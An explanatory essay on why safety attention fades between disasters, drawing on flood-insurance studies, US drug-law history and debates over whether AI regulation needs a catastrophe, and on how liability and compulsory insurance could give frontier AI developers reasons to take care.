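# Keeping safety attention alive without a disaster: liability, standing warnings and institutional memory

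## Why safety rules follow disasters and why attention fades

Many of the rules, inspections and penalties that governments and industries use to prevent accidents were introduced after a catastrophe. An oil spill or a reactor accident draws the attention of the public and legislators to a danger that specialists may have described years before, and for a while legislators pass measures that had no chance earlier. Then attention moves elsewhere, and caution tends to slip back to its old level even where the danger has not changed. With rare and severe hazards, the practical problem is therefore how to keep people careful through the long stretches when nothing goes wrong. People who run dams, banks and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models, now face it too, and waiting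 for a catastrophe to motivate care would mean suffering great harm first.

### How a disaster changes policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the policy agenda, the short list of matters officials are actually working on. John Kingdon coined the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how it fits into his wider theory. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions, which specialists may have drafted long before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream contains the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials read it. When the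 three streams come together, a window of opportunity opens, and people can push through reforms they favour.

Officials can also learn of a problem without a disaster, through worsening statistics or an unfavourable evaluation of an existing programme. Kingdon thought these signals were often too weak on their own, and that problems needed "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. On this account, reform after a disaster can be quick because the solution already exists and only needs attention. The window for reform is also short. DeLeo and colleagues say it lasts roughly as long as the public and the media are following the disaster and the recovery.

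Kingdon defined focusing events loosely. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) made the definition precise enough to use in studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm could follow, the harm must be concentrated on a definable place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. DeLeo and colleagues applied these conditions to COVID-19, which had killed over two million people when they wrote, and concluded that the pandemic did not qualify because it spread everywhere, unfolded over months, and resembled something experts had expected. Officials usually learn of gradual harm through a worsening statistic. The distinction between gradual and sudden harm is not always clear, though, since cases in the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose so fast that they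 affected officials almost as a sudden shock would.

Birkland also wrote of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change policy. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill, with its highly visible damage, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in the US Congress over oil-spill legislation. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less tangible effects, occurred in a field that was already polarised, and led to less policy change. Organised groups also influence the outcome, and Birkland (1998) observed in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that some work to spread an issue after an event while others work to contain it. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings in the United States as their example of events that capture the agenda but seldom change policy. They add that a new law is poor evidence of learning, since many laws of this kind only increase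 funding for existing programmes.

### The issue-attention cycle

Kingdon's theory explains how the window opens. The best-known account of what happens afterwards is the older issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972) described in *Up and down with ecology*. Downs argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is important and remains largely unsolved. The cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists but the public takes little notice. The second stage combines alarmed discovery with euphoric enthusiasm for fixing the problem. In the third, people realise what significant progress would cost, just as their alarm is wearing off. Interest then gradually declines, and the issue enters the post-problem stage.

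Downs relied on his own impression of the environmental debate, without measuring anything. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy field had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67% of the activity fell in the 1970s (which they extended to mid-1982). Peaks generally came during or just after the height of public concern.

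In the five fields where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, organisational activity averaged 66% higher afterwards. This complicates the gloomy reading of Downs, who had himself allowed for something similar. He wrote that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than undiscovered ones. So an episode of alarm can leave behind agencies, staff and budgets, though it is harder to say how much safety they deliver. Peters and Hogwood concede that a reorganisation may change an agency's structure without changing its work. An agency can also continue after the public has lost interest and still forget what it was set up to prevent.

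### How fast precaution decays

Attention decay is the tendency of people's concern and precautions to return to their earlier level in the years after a disaster. To measure it, researchers need a precaution that people must keep choosing, at a steady price, against a danger that stays the same. American flood insurance comes close. Ordinary home policies exclude floods, so homeowners must decide every year whether to buy separate cover from a federal programme, and a past flood does not raise the premium.

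Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the programme's records to every large regional flood for which a US president declared a disaster. The main panel runs from 1990 to 2007 and covers 643 such floods in counties that hold 93% of the population. For each village, town or city, Gallagher compared policies per person in the years around a flood with the year before it, controlling for fixed features of the place and trends in its state. Gallagher treats the year in which a flood strikes as a matter of chance once those are accounted for.

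Before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies showed no trend. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its earlier level, a modest increase that would take a town from 100 policies to about 109. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. Places that flooded again went through the same spike and decline.

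Nine years may be an underestimate, because the shorter panel cannot account for floods before it began. In the longer record, which starts in 1980, the effect took about fifteen years to disappear, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), a plain-language summary of the research.

Gallagher found little support for the explanation that homeowners reasonably dropped their insurance because their towns had built defences after a flood. Most large flood-control works predate 1980, and the pattern repeats in towns that flood more than once. The pattern also doesn't fit a person who learns from the whole record. Such a person would estimate the yearly chance of a flood as (S + α) / (t + α + β), where S is the number of floods in t years and α and β represent the person's initial beliefs. With decades of data, one more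 flood would hardly change the estimate.

In an invented example that ignores starting beliefs, a town has had five floods in fifty years, so a homeowner who weighs every year equally estimates the risk at 10% a year. A new flood raises the estimate to just under 12%, and after five dry years it is still near 11%. If the homeowner instead gives each year only four-fifths of the weight of the year after it, the estimate rises from the same 10% to 28% after the flood and falls to about 9% after five dry years. The real insurance figures followed this second pattern. In Gallagher's simulations, the full-memory model produced too small a jump and too slow a decline, and the best fit always came from a model that discounted older floods.

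The decline in take-up could reflect people moving as well as individuals forgetting, since newcomers may know nothing of a flood that happened before they arrived. Gallagher had only community totals, so he could not distinguish a policy dropped by a forgetful owner from one that lapsed when a house changed owners. The evidence is mixed. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities and stayed comparatively high in shrinking ones, which suggests turnover, but counties with high and low in-migration did not differ significantly. A model without forgetting, in which residents know only about floods that happened while they lived in the county, could also reproduce the spike and the decline. The two explanations call for different remedies, because residents who forgot need reminders, while newcomers need to learn about the flood for the first time.

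Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that had no flood but shared a television market with one that did. It rose by 3.1% in the flood year, compared with 7.9% in flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. Within the television market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood. It also did not depend on whether the flooded county had a similar flood history, although a flood in a similar county should be the most informative about local risk. Local stations in markets with a major flood ran more than three times as many stories on large floods as stations elsewhere. People seem to have responded to how much flooding they saw, with little regard for what it meant for their own homes. A flood can apparently raise concern in places it doesn't damage, but that concern also fades. Social media may work differently. *Temporal dynamics of social media impact on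 flood insurance take-up* (Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the association between social media and insurance take-up depends on the timing relative to the flood.

A later study, *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023), found a faster return to normal. It covered places where flood insurance is voluntary. A disaster declaration raised take-up by 7% in the following year, but the effect was gone after five years, and sooner in inland states. A second flood soon after the first produced a substantially larger response. The study cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance, so these increases start from a low base.

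In *Learning from experience*, however, Ortega found that after one large storm, the rise in insurance disappeared after three years among homes inside the official flood zone but persisted among those just outside it. One possible explanation is that the storm only reminded owners inside the zone of a risk the maps already showed, while owners outside learned something new. If so, the decline in the national averages hides some lasting learning, though a single storm is weak evidence for a general rule.

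### Caution over nine centuries

Insurance records go back only a few decades. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) used the location of villages to look much further back. It covered 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded within 25 years before or 50 years after one of seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. The study measured the height of each historic centre above the nearest watercourse, because people who remember a flood would be expected to build higher up.

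For about 25 years after a flood, or one generation, people built new settlements further above the water than the previous generation had. The second generation built at roughly the old heights again, and the heights did not change significantly in the third or fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. They think the chronicles that recorded the floods did little to change where people built.

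The study has weaknesses, and the paper lists several. Founders in the rest of the Czech lands, the intended comparison group, also moved uphill, and by more than those in the Vltava basin. A plausible explanation is that the same floods struck much of Central Europe, but that leaves the study without a clean control group. A second measure, the share of new settlements inside the modern hundred-year flood zone, showed no significant difference between the periods before and after floods taken as a whole. Dates for the medieval villages are uncertain. Founders may also have remembered the floods and still chosen the riverbank, because they needed water every day and a great flood came once in several generations. The study is weak evidence for a precise figure of 25 years, but better evidence that precaution can lapse well before the hazard returns. The gaps between the seven floods ranged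 from 61 to 224 years, so by this estimate the caution that followed each of the first six floods had gone before the next one arrived.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people take more care for five years after a disaster and that the disaster happens every fifty years on average. Care is then high for a tenth of the time. If the disaster recurs exactly every fifty years, it always happens when care is low. If it strikes at random, with a 2% chance each year, the chance that the next one falls within the five careful years is a little under 10%. A stronger initial reaction would hardly help, because it would not change the other forty-five years.

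### Three alternatives, and what to ask of them

Gallagher mentions a modest remedy for flood insurance, which is to use contracts that run for several years or renew automatically, so that a decision made while attention is high stays in force after attention drops. Most homeowners pay 30–40% more than the programme's own estimate of their expected losses, so locking them in may not benefit them. Three broader mechanisms are meant to maintain precaution even without a recent disaster.

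Money at risk means the losses a firm or its owners will bear if harm occurs, through liability, insurance premiums, bonds or lost income. A firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it even when there has been no recent disaster.

A standing warning is a public sign of danger that is always present or regularly updated, such as a pollution reading or an incident register. It is meant to keep people's attention on the danger continuously, as television coverage did for a few years in Gallagher's unflooded towns.

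Institutional memory is the knowledge of past failures that an organisation keeps in its rules, records, training and people. Its advocates rely on fixed routines to refresh it, such as yearly training, scheduled reassessment or outside inspection, because a record that nobody reopens may have as little effect as the Czech chronicles did.

Four questions apply to each of these mechanisms. Does it reduce harm, or only produce paperwork or concern? Does it last through quiet years, when the flood evidence suggests it would fade? Does it work for rare and very large harms, which a firm may be unable to pay for and an organisation may never have experienced? Can it start without a disaster? A mechanism could pass the first three tests and fail the last if legislators will create it only in the brief window after a catastrophe.

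## The view that only a disaster moves the rules

Several people close to AI policy believe, roughly, that legislators act only after a catastrophe. A serious political argument and some well-documented history support this view. If they are right, none of these three mechanisms will be in place before a new industry's first catastrophe.

### Why precaution loses in quiet years

A safety rule costs a few organised firms money now. Its benefits come later and are spread across many people, mostly as accidents that never happen, so the people it saves never find out that it saved them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs five companies $200 million a year each and saves 300 million people an average of $10 a year each in expected losses. The rule is worth three times its cost, but each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would write to a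 senator over $10.

Elected officials have little to gain from prevention either. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* cites an estimate that every dollar spent on mitigation, work done in advance to limit the damage from natural hazards, brings four dollars in benefits. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996 the US government's main mitigation grants came to less than 2% of its spending on general disaster relief. The Clinton administration had learned from the poor response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that fast relief brings political benefits. The mitigation grants went only to places that had already suffered a disaster, and Congress did not create a programme for acting beforehand against all natural hazards until 2000.

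Project Impact shows how hard it is to defend disaster prevention. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started the project in 1997, and it built local partnerships to reduce disaster damage. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, nearby Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters credited the project. The Bush administration cancelled it that year as ineffective, and some members of Congress tried but failed to restore $25 million of funding. Birkland notes that few disasters had tested the project, so its defenders had no firm evidence that it worked.

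Demands for evidence can hold back AI rules in a similar way. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from such models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and argues that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Because a harm that has never happened leaves no record, a legislator who requires such a record before acting is waiting for the first disaster, perhaps without meaning to.

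People who ask for evidence reasonably worry that rules aimed at an imagined harm may cost a great deal and miss the real one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, object that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of catastrophic AI risk. But that objection will stand until a catastrophe happens. After one, an official who opposes a safety bill has to explain why to the families of identifiable victims.

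### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

The best-known examples come from American drug law. By the 1930s the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was widely known to be obsolete, because the government had no power to review a product before it went on sale. Reformers introduced a replacement in 1933. To build support, officials exhibited harmful products in a display that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". Every product in it was legal at the time, as the FDA (the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States) notes in its history of the law. Industry and advertisers fought the bill hard, while organised women's clubs provided most of its public support. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress still had not acted.

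In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold sulfanilamide, one of the new sulfa drugs, as a liquid meant to appeal to children. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity testing, and the company had not tested the mixture. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a medical history of the case, puts the number of deaths at 105, and USP, which sets standards for medicines, puts it at 107. Many of the dead were children. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it.

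Ballentine writes only that the deaths "hastened" the law, and with most of the disputes settled, it might have passed a few years later anyway. In the FDA's account, the deaths had a larger role, because the public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions to prevent a repetition. According to an older FDA history, this was "neither the first nor the last time" that Congress passed a public health bill only after a medical disaster.

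It happened again in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and his reform bill would also have made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. By early summer other senators had weakened it badly. Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad had taken for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve it without better evidence that it was safe. The *Washington Post* published her story in July 1962. Congress then strengthened the stalled bill and passed it, and President Kennedy signed it that October. Since then, manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

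Thalidomide supports the view less neatly than the sulfanilamide case does. For Americans it was largely a near miss. Kelsey could hold the drug back because the 1938 law had given the FDA applications to review, so a law passed after one disaster prevented most of another a quarter of a century later. The new requirement to prove that drugs were effective also had little to do with what had gone wrong, since thalidomide worked well enough as a sedative but was dangerous. Kefauver already had a solution ready, much as Kingdon's theory would predict, and the scandal got it passed.

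### Who says this about AI

The most quoted statement of this view comes from an unnamed executive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told NDTV in February 2026 that the head of one leading AI company considers the outlook so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would make governments regulate. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, reports a later conversation in which Russell told the same story and described the executive's alternative, in which governments stay out and something larger and irreversible happens. Asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like, Russell suggested a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, or an engineered pathogen.

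One anonymous executive's view, reported second hand, is too little evidence for Gilman's conclusion that "the industry's own leadership" now expects to need a disaster. Russell says that other chief executives have privately admitted the danger and wished they could stop. Two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have said publicly that they would stop if everyone else agreed to. But an executive can feel trapped by competition without believing that only mass casualties will make governments intervene. That belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down alone.

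Others have independently reached similar conclusions. Mario Herger, a technology researcher in Silicon Valley, wrote in 2021 that AI safety would become a priority only once an attack led an AI to kill thousands of people or steal hundreds of billions of euros. He called this an "AI Pearl Harbor", a phrase Cuthbertson (2025) revived in the newspaper article *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, makes a narrower claim. It thinks a significant disruption will probably be necessary to break the deadlock over binding global agreements on AI governance, but it does not make this claim about national laws.

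*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel about which "shock event" might move AI regulation, held at a 2026 conference in Dublin run by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. The panel focused on cyber incidents, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. Simon MacDougall, who framed the discussion, said that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all matter. His examples of shocks included the sinking of the *Titanic* and Edward Snowden's leak of surveillance documents, which showed people something that was already going on.

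Policy might also change as incidents of harm to children accumulate. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University told the panel that society has very little tolerance for such harm and that "more incidents will lead to more regulation". Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute was less sure that the evidence would be available. He said that action on social media had required evidence from whistleblowers and companies' internal studies, and that a child's one-on-one conversations with a chatbot are even harder to observe.

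### Disasters that taught little, or taught the wrong thing

A disaster may not be enough to change the rules, even if one is necessary. Russell told Gilman that Chernobyl killed about four thousand people and COVID-19 about twenty million. Chatham House credits Chernobyl with binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. It says the pandemic has produced no robust international system for handling similar threats, and that important parts of the new Pandemic Agreement are missing or non-binding.

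Chatham House explains the difference by comparing the pandemic with two other crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Large reforms followed. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan. During the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

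Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since Chatham House drew its conditions for success from the same cases. But they give some reason to doubt that an AI disaster would play out like Chernobyl. Investigators can take months to establish who launched a cyberattack, and governments competing over AI would have a strong incentive to accuse each other in the meantime. The AI safety institutes are also far younger and weaker than the central banks were in 2008.

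Governments can also react strongly and learn the wrong lesson. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well under terrible conditions, and problems elsewhere, such as in intelligence, better explained the failure to stop the attacks. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and gave its preparedness work to another office. Money went into equipment for responding to terrorist attacks, and attention to natural hazards declined. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed New Orleans, and the following year Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA. Birkland concedes that FEMA was already in decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have defeated any agency, but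 the focus on terrorism had still left the government less ready for a natural disaster.

### Why earthquakes taught more than hurricanes

What happens between disasters seems to affect how much people learn from them. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland compared how the *New York Times* covered earthquakes and hurricanes from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 345 earthquake stories, 210 appeared when no particular earthquake was in the news, compared with 13 of 376 for hurricanes. Reporters mostly wrote about hurricanes when one was approaching or had just struck.

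Among stories reporting an event, 19% of those about earthquakes discussed the underlying science and 16% discussed mitigation, compared with 4% for each in those about hurricanes. Earthquake coverage often discussed the possibility of a larger earthquake in future. Birkland found so little discussion of future hurricane risk that he did not create a category for it.

Earthquake safety had the support of an organised professional community. In 1977, partly in response to earlier earthquakes in Alaska and California, Congress created a national programme that paid for research into predicting earthquakes and limiting their damage. Windstorms got a programme modelled on it only in 2004. A standing body of seismologists and engineers gives reporters someone to call in a year without an earthquake. When one strikes, these specialists can explain why some buildings collapsed and others stood,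 and they have proposals ready. Their role matters more because natural hazards rarely produce a popular movement. Rebuilding is the best time to prepare for the next disaster, but Birkland observes that people tend to lose interest in mitigation once reconstruction is under way, leaving technical experts to keep raising the subject.

Newspaper stories are an indirect measure of learning, however, and part of the difference comes from the hazards themselves. Forecasters can track a hurricane for days, which draws coverage towards the approaching storm, while earthquakes strike without that kind of warning, so people speculate about the next one. Expertise also did not always become policy. Outside California, states did little planning for earthquakes, and Birkland could not show that greater attention to mitigation had changed how officials behaved over the long term.

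### When the first lesson comes too late

The history in this section cannot show that a disaster is *necessary* to change the rules, because it draws on laws that followed disasters. A fair test would also count the rules that legislators made without one. Some governments have already acted on AI out of alarm alone. By Gilman's account, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release in 2026 because the model had shown in testing that it could mount cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, so such alarm can also be brief.

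A more serious problem is that the first disaster may do irreversible harm. A disaster can lead to better rules only if it is bad enough to make legislators act and limited enough to leave them able to. The anonymous executive's "best case" assumes a disaster within that range, but there is no particular reason to expect the first one to fall within it. Past success may also be misleading evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that this run of success contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

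People who hold this view reply that they are describing politics, not recommending waiting for a disaster. Their other statements support this. Russell told reporters at the New Delhi AI summit that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and, as Fortune (2026) reports, called this a "total dereliction of duty". In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that developers should have to meet safety conditions before releasing a system, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Chatham House wants governments to strengthen AI safety institutes and negotiate agreements in advance, so that officials can put them into effect quickly in a crisis.

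The reply answers the charge of complacency, but the prediction can still do damage if officials believe it and stop trying. Preparation faces the same political difficulty as any other precaution, as the supporters of Project Impact discovered, but it costs less and provokes less opposition than a rule that binds companies immediately. As a middle course, Casper and colleagues propose rules about how developers work, such as requirements to document and disclose, which would produce the evidence that sceptical legislators say they lack. The drug reformers of 1933 could not get their bill through Congress, but they had written it and argued over it for four years, so Congress had a bill to pass when the deaths came.

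## The case for putting money at risk

Homeowners in Gallagher's flood study received an insurance bill every year, but the extra policies still disappeared. A yearly bill does little to keep people careful if they can stop paying it. Advocates of putting money at risk favor a stronger arrangement, in which a firm cannot run a dangerous business without facing the cost of the harm it might do, either in court or through insurance that the law requires it to carry.

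Insurance matters because it charges for an accident before it happens. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $1 billion. A manager who runs it for five years has a 95% chance of never seeing the accident, and can easily treat the cost as zero. An insurer that charged the average loss would bill the plant $10 million every year, whether or not anyone there remembered the last accident, and the manager would have to explain the bill in every budget. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes this as turning very uncertain costs after the event into very certain costs before it.

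Part of this mechanism already exists. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that this duty covers frontier AI developers without any new statute, although they found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models.

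### How a liable firm decides how careful to be

The standard account of how liability affects safety comes from Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School. Let x be what a firm spends on care in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if the accident happens. The expected yearly cost to society is then

x + p(x)L

The best level of care minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected loss. At that level, one more dollar spent on care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so a firm with enough money to pay bears the whole sum itself. It therefore chooses the best level of care out of self-interest, and nobody has to inspect it or tell it what to do.

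This breaks down if the firm cannot pay. In his first paper on the subject, Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. A firm with assets A can lose no more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The amount of care lost depends on how well safety spending works. In an invented case where doubling the spending always halves the chance of an accident, a firm with a tenth of the assets it would need spends about a third of the right amount and runs about three times the right risk.

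A judgment-proof firm may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell imagined an electricity company that has only $100 million to lose and, for that reason alone, builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer's system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safety programme costing $200 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The programme would save society an average of $500 million a year, two and a half times its cost. Under strict liability, a developer with $10 billion of assets can lose only that amount, so the programme saves it an average of $50 million a year, and it does not spend the $200 million. It would need $40 billion of assets before the programme paid for itself.

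A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, would lower that figure. Shavell showed that the incentive to take care is stronger under this rule because proper care removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. If courts treated the programme as the standard of reasonable care, a developer with just over $20 billion would adopt it, but the one with $10 billion still would not.

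Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry insurance for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the average yearly loss. The premium is $1 billion a year without the programme and $500 million with it. Because the premium reflects the whole loss, the developer saves $500 million by spending $200 million, so it adopts the programme.

| Arrangement | Developer's average yearly cost of harm without the programme | With the programme | Saving | Does it spend $200 million? |
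|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of assets, no insurance | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects care | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium regardless of care | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | No |
| $10 billion of cover, premium reflects care, own assets also exposed | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | No |

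Insurance capped at $10 billion doesn't change the decision. The programme cuts the premium on this smaller policy from $100 million to $50 million. It also reduces the risk to the developer's own $10 billion, which is exposed once the policy runs out, but that saves at most another $50 million. The total saving is at most half of what the programme costs. The remaining $80 billion of harm falls on the victims or the taxpayer, so neither the developer nor the insurer has a financial reason to prevent it.

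The developer will not buy full cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise never bear. It expects to lose $100 million a year if uninsured, but would pay $700 million a year if fully insured and careful, including the cost of the programme. Shavell proved more generally that a firm buys no liability insurance unless required to if it cares only about its average return and could owe more than it has.

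That $700 million is also the lowest cost at which society can have this system. If the system brings in less than that, compulsory cover stops the business, as it should. But compulsory cover can also stop businesses that are worth having. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that a worthwhile firm may be unable to pay the premium because it is due now, while the benefits of the firm's activity may arrive only later. He therefore concluded that the best legal requirement may well be less than full cover. In the worked example, though, lower cover weakens the incentive to run the programme.

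### Whether the insurer can see what the firm does

Under full cover, running the safety programme lowers the developer's premium only if the insurer knows whether the developer runs it. If the insurer cannot tell, it charges $1 billion either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when its own $10 billion was at stake. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Shavell noted a further, smaller effect of the premium itself, because someone with $100,000 who pays $10,000 for cover has only $90,000 left to lose.

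Shavell found that when insurers can't tell how careful a firm is, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets may work better than compulsory insurance. The requirement keeps out firms with little to lose, without weakening the incentives of the rest. But in his model it doesn't make the remaining firms any more careful, and it excludes some firms whose activities would do more good than harm.

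Shavell reached these results with a much simplified model in which all accidents are the same size, insurers have no running costs, and the parties are individuals. He thought many of the conclusions, though not all, would carry over to firms.

Real insurers can influence a firm through more than the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples from several industries. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the nuclear power plants it covers and adjusts each premium based on the results. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with more than a password. Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the customer, or refuse to pay a claim after gross negligence.

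Some insurers have tried to reduce the hazards they insure against. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and later lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. In the late 1990s, when people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, insurers excluded such losses from their policies and pressed customers to fix their systems. In that case, alarming stories were enough to make insurers act without a disaster.

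Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it makes more money if fewer accidents happen, so it has a reason to help its customers reduce risk. But when the policy comes up for renewal, a rival that didn't pay for the safety improvements can offer the safer customer a lower price. Competing insurers may therefore invest too little in safety. This is less of a problem for a monopoly, or for a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, who benefit directly from fewer losses.

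### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

These tools don't guarantee that insurance makes an industry safer, because every policy also creates some moral hazard. Trout proposes a two-step test. The first step is to ask what makes uninsured firms less careful than they should be. The causes can include being judgment-proof, competition that rewards haste, the hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence. If liability and the market already produce about the right amount of care, an insurer has nothing to correct, and moral hazard can only do damage.

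By this test, insurance is most useful against rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without lawsuits. People living near a reactor have no such influence over its owner, who may go years without thinking about them.

The second step is to ask whether insurers will work to reduce risk. Trout expects them to make more effort when a few large firms buy large policies, and cites insurance insiders who say that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers and mutuals do better than general insurers. Insurers do worse when harm emerges decades later, as it did with asbestos, because by then the premium has little connection to anyone's conduct. They also struggle with criminals, who change their methods, and with technology that changes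 quickly.

The worst failures arise because a liability insurer covers lawsuits against its customers, and it can reduce those lawsuits without reducing harm. Trout cites cases in which insurers helped customers bury damaging information or coached them through box-ticking exercises. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer may prefer low safety standards, because courts tend to judge a firm against the usual practice in its industry.

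Trout therefore favours strict liability, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvre. Shavell, however, argues that negligence gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take care. Compulsory insurance makes the choice between the rules easier if it is enough to cover the harm, because the firm's lack of money then matters much less.

Frontier AI passes the first step easily. Developers are racing for market share, and one company's safety research also benefits its rivals. Developers also face a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The developer that moves fastest towards powerful AI is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

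The industry does less well on the second step. The buyers would be few and large, which helps, but the technology changes fast, the law is unsettled and insurers have almost no record of losses. Trout doesn't try to measure how strong any of these factors is, so a legislator could use the test to design a better scheme but not to predict how much harm it would prevent.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

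Trout noted in 2024 that most early work on AI liability ignored catastrophic losses. He named one exception, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose proposal addresses harms too large for courts to collect damages for or insurers to cover. Weil would have courts impose punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a developer causes a smaller harm that reveals it also risked an uninsurable one.

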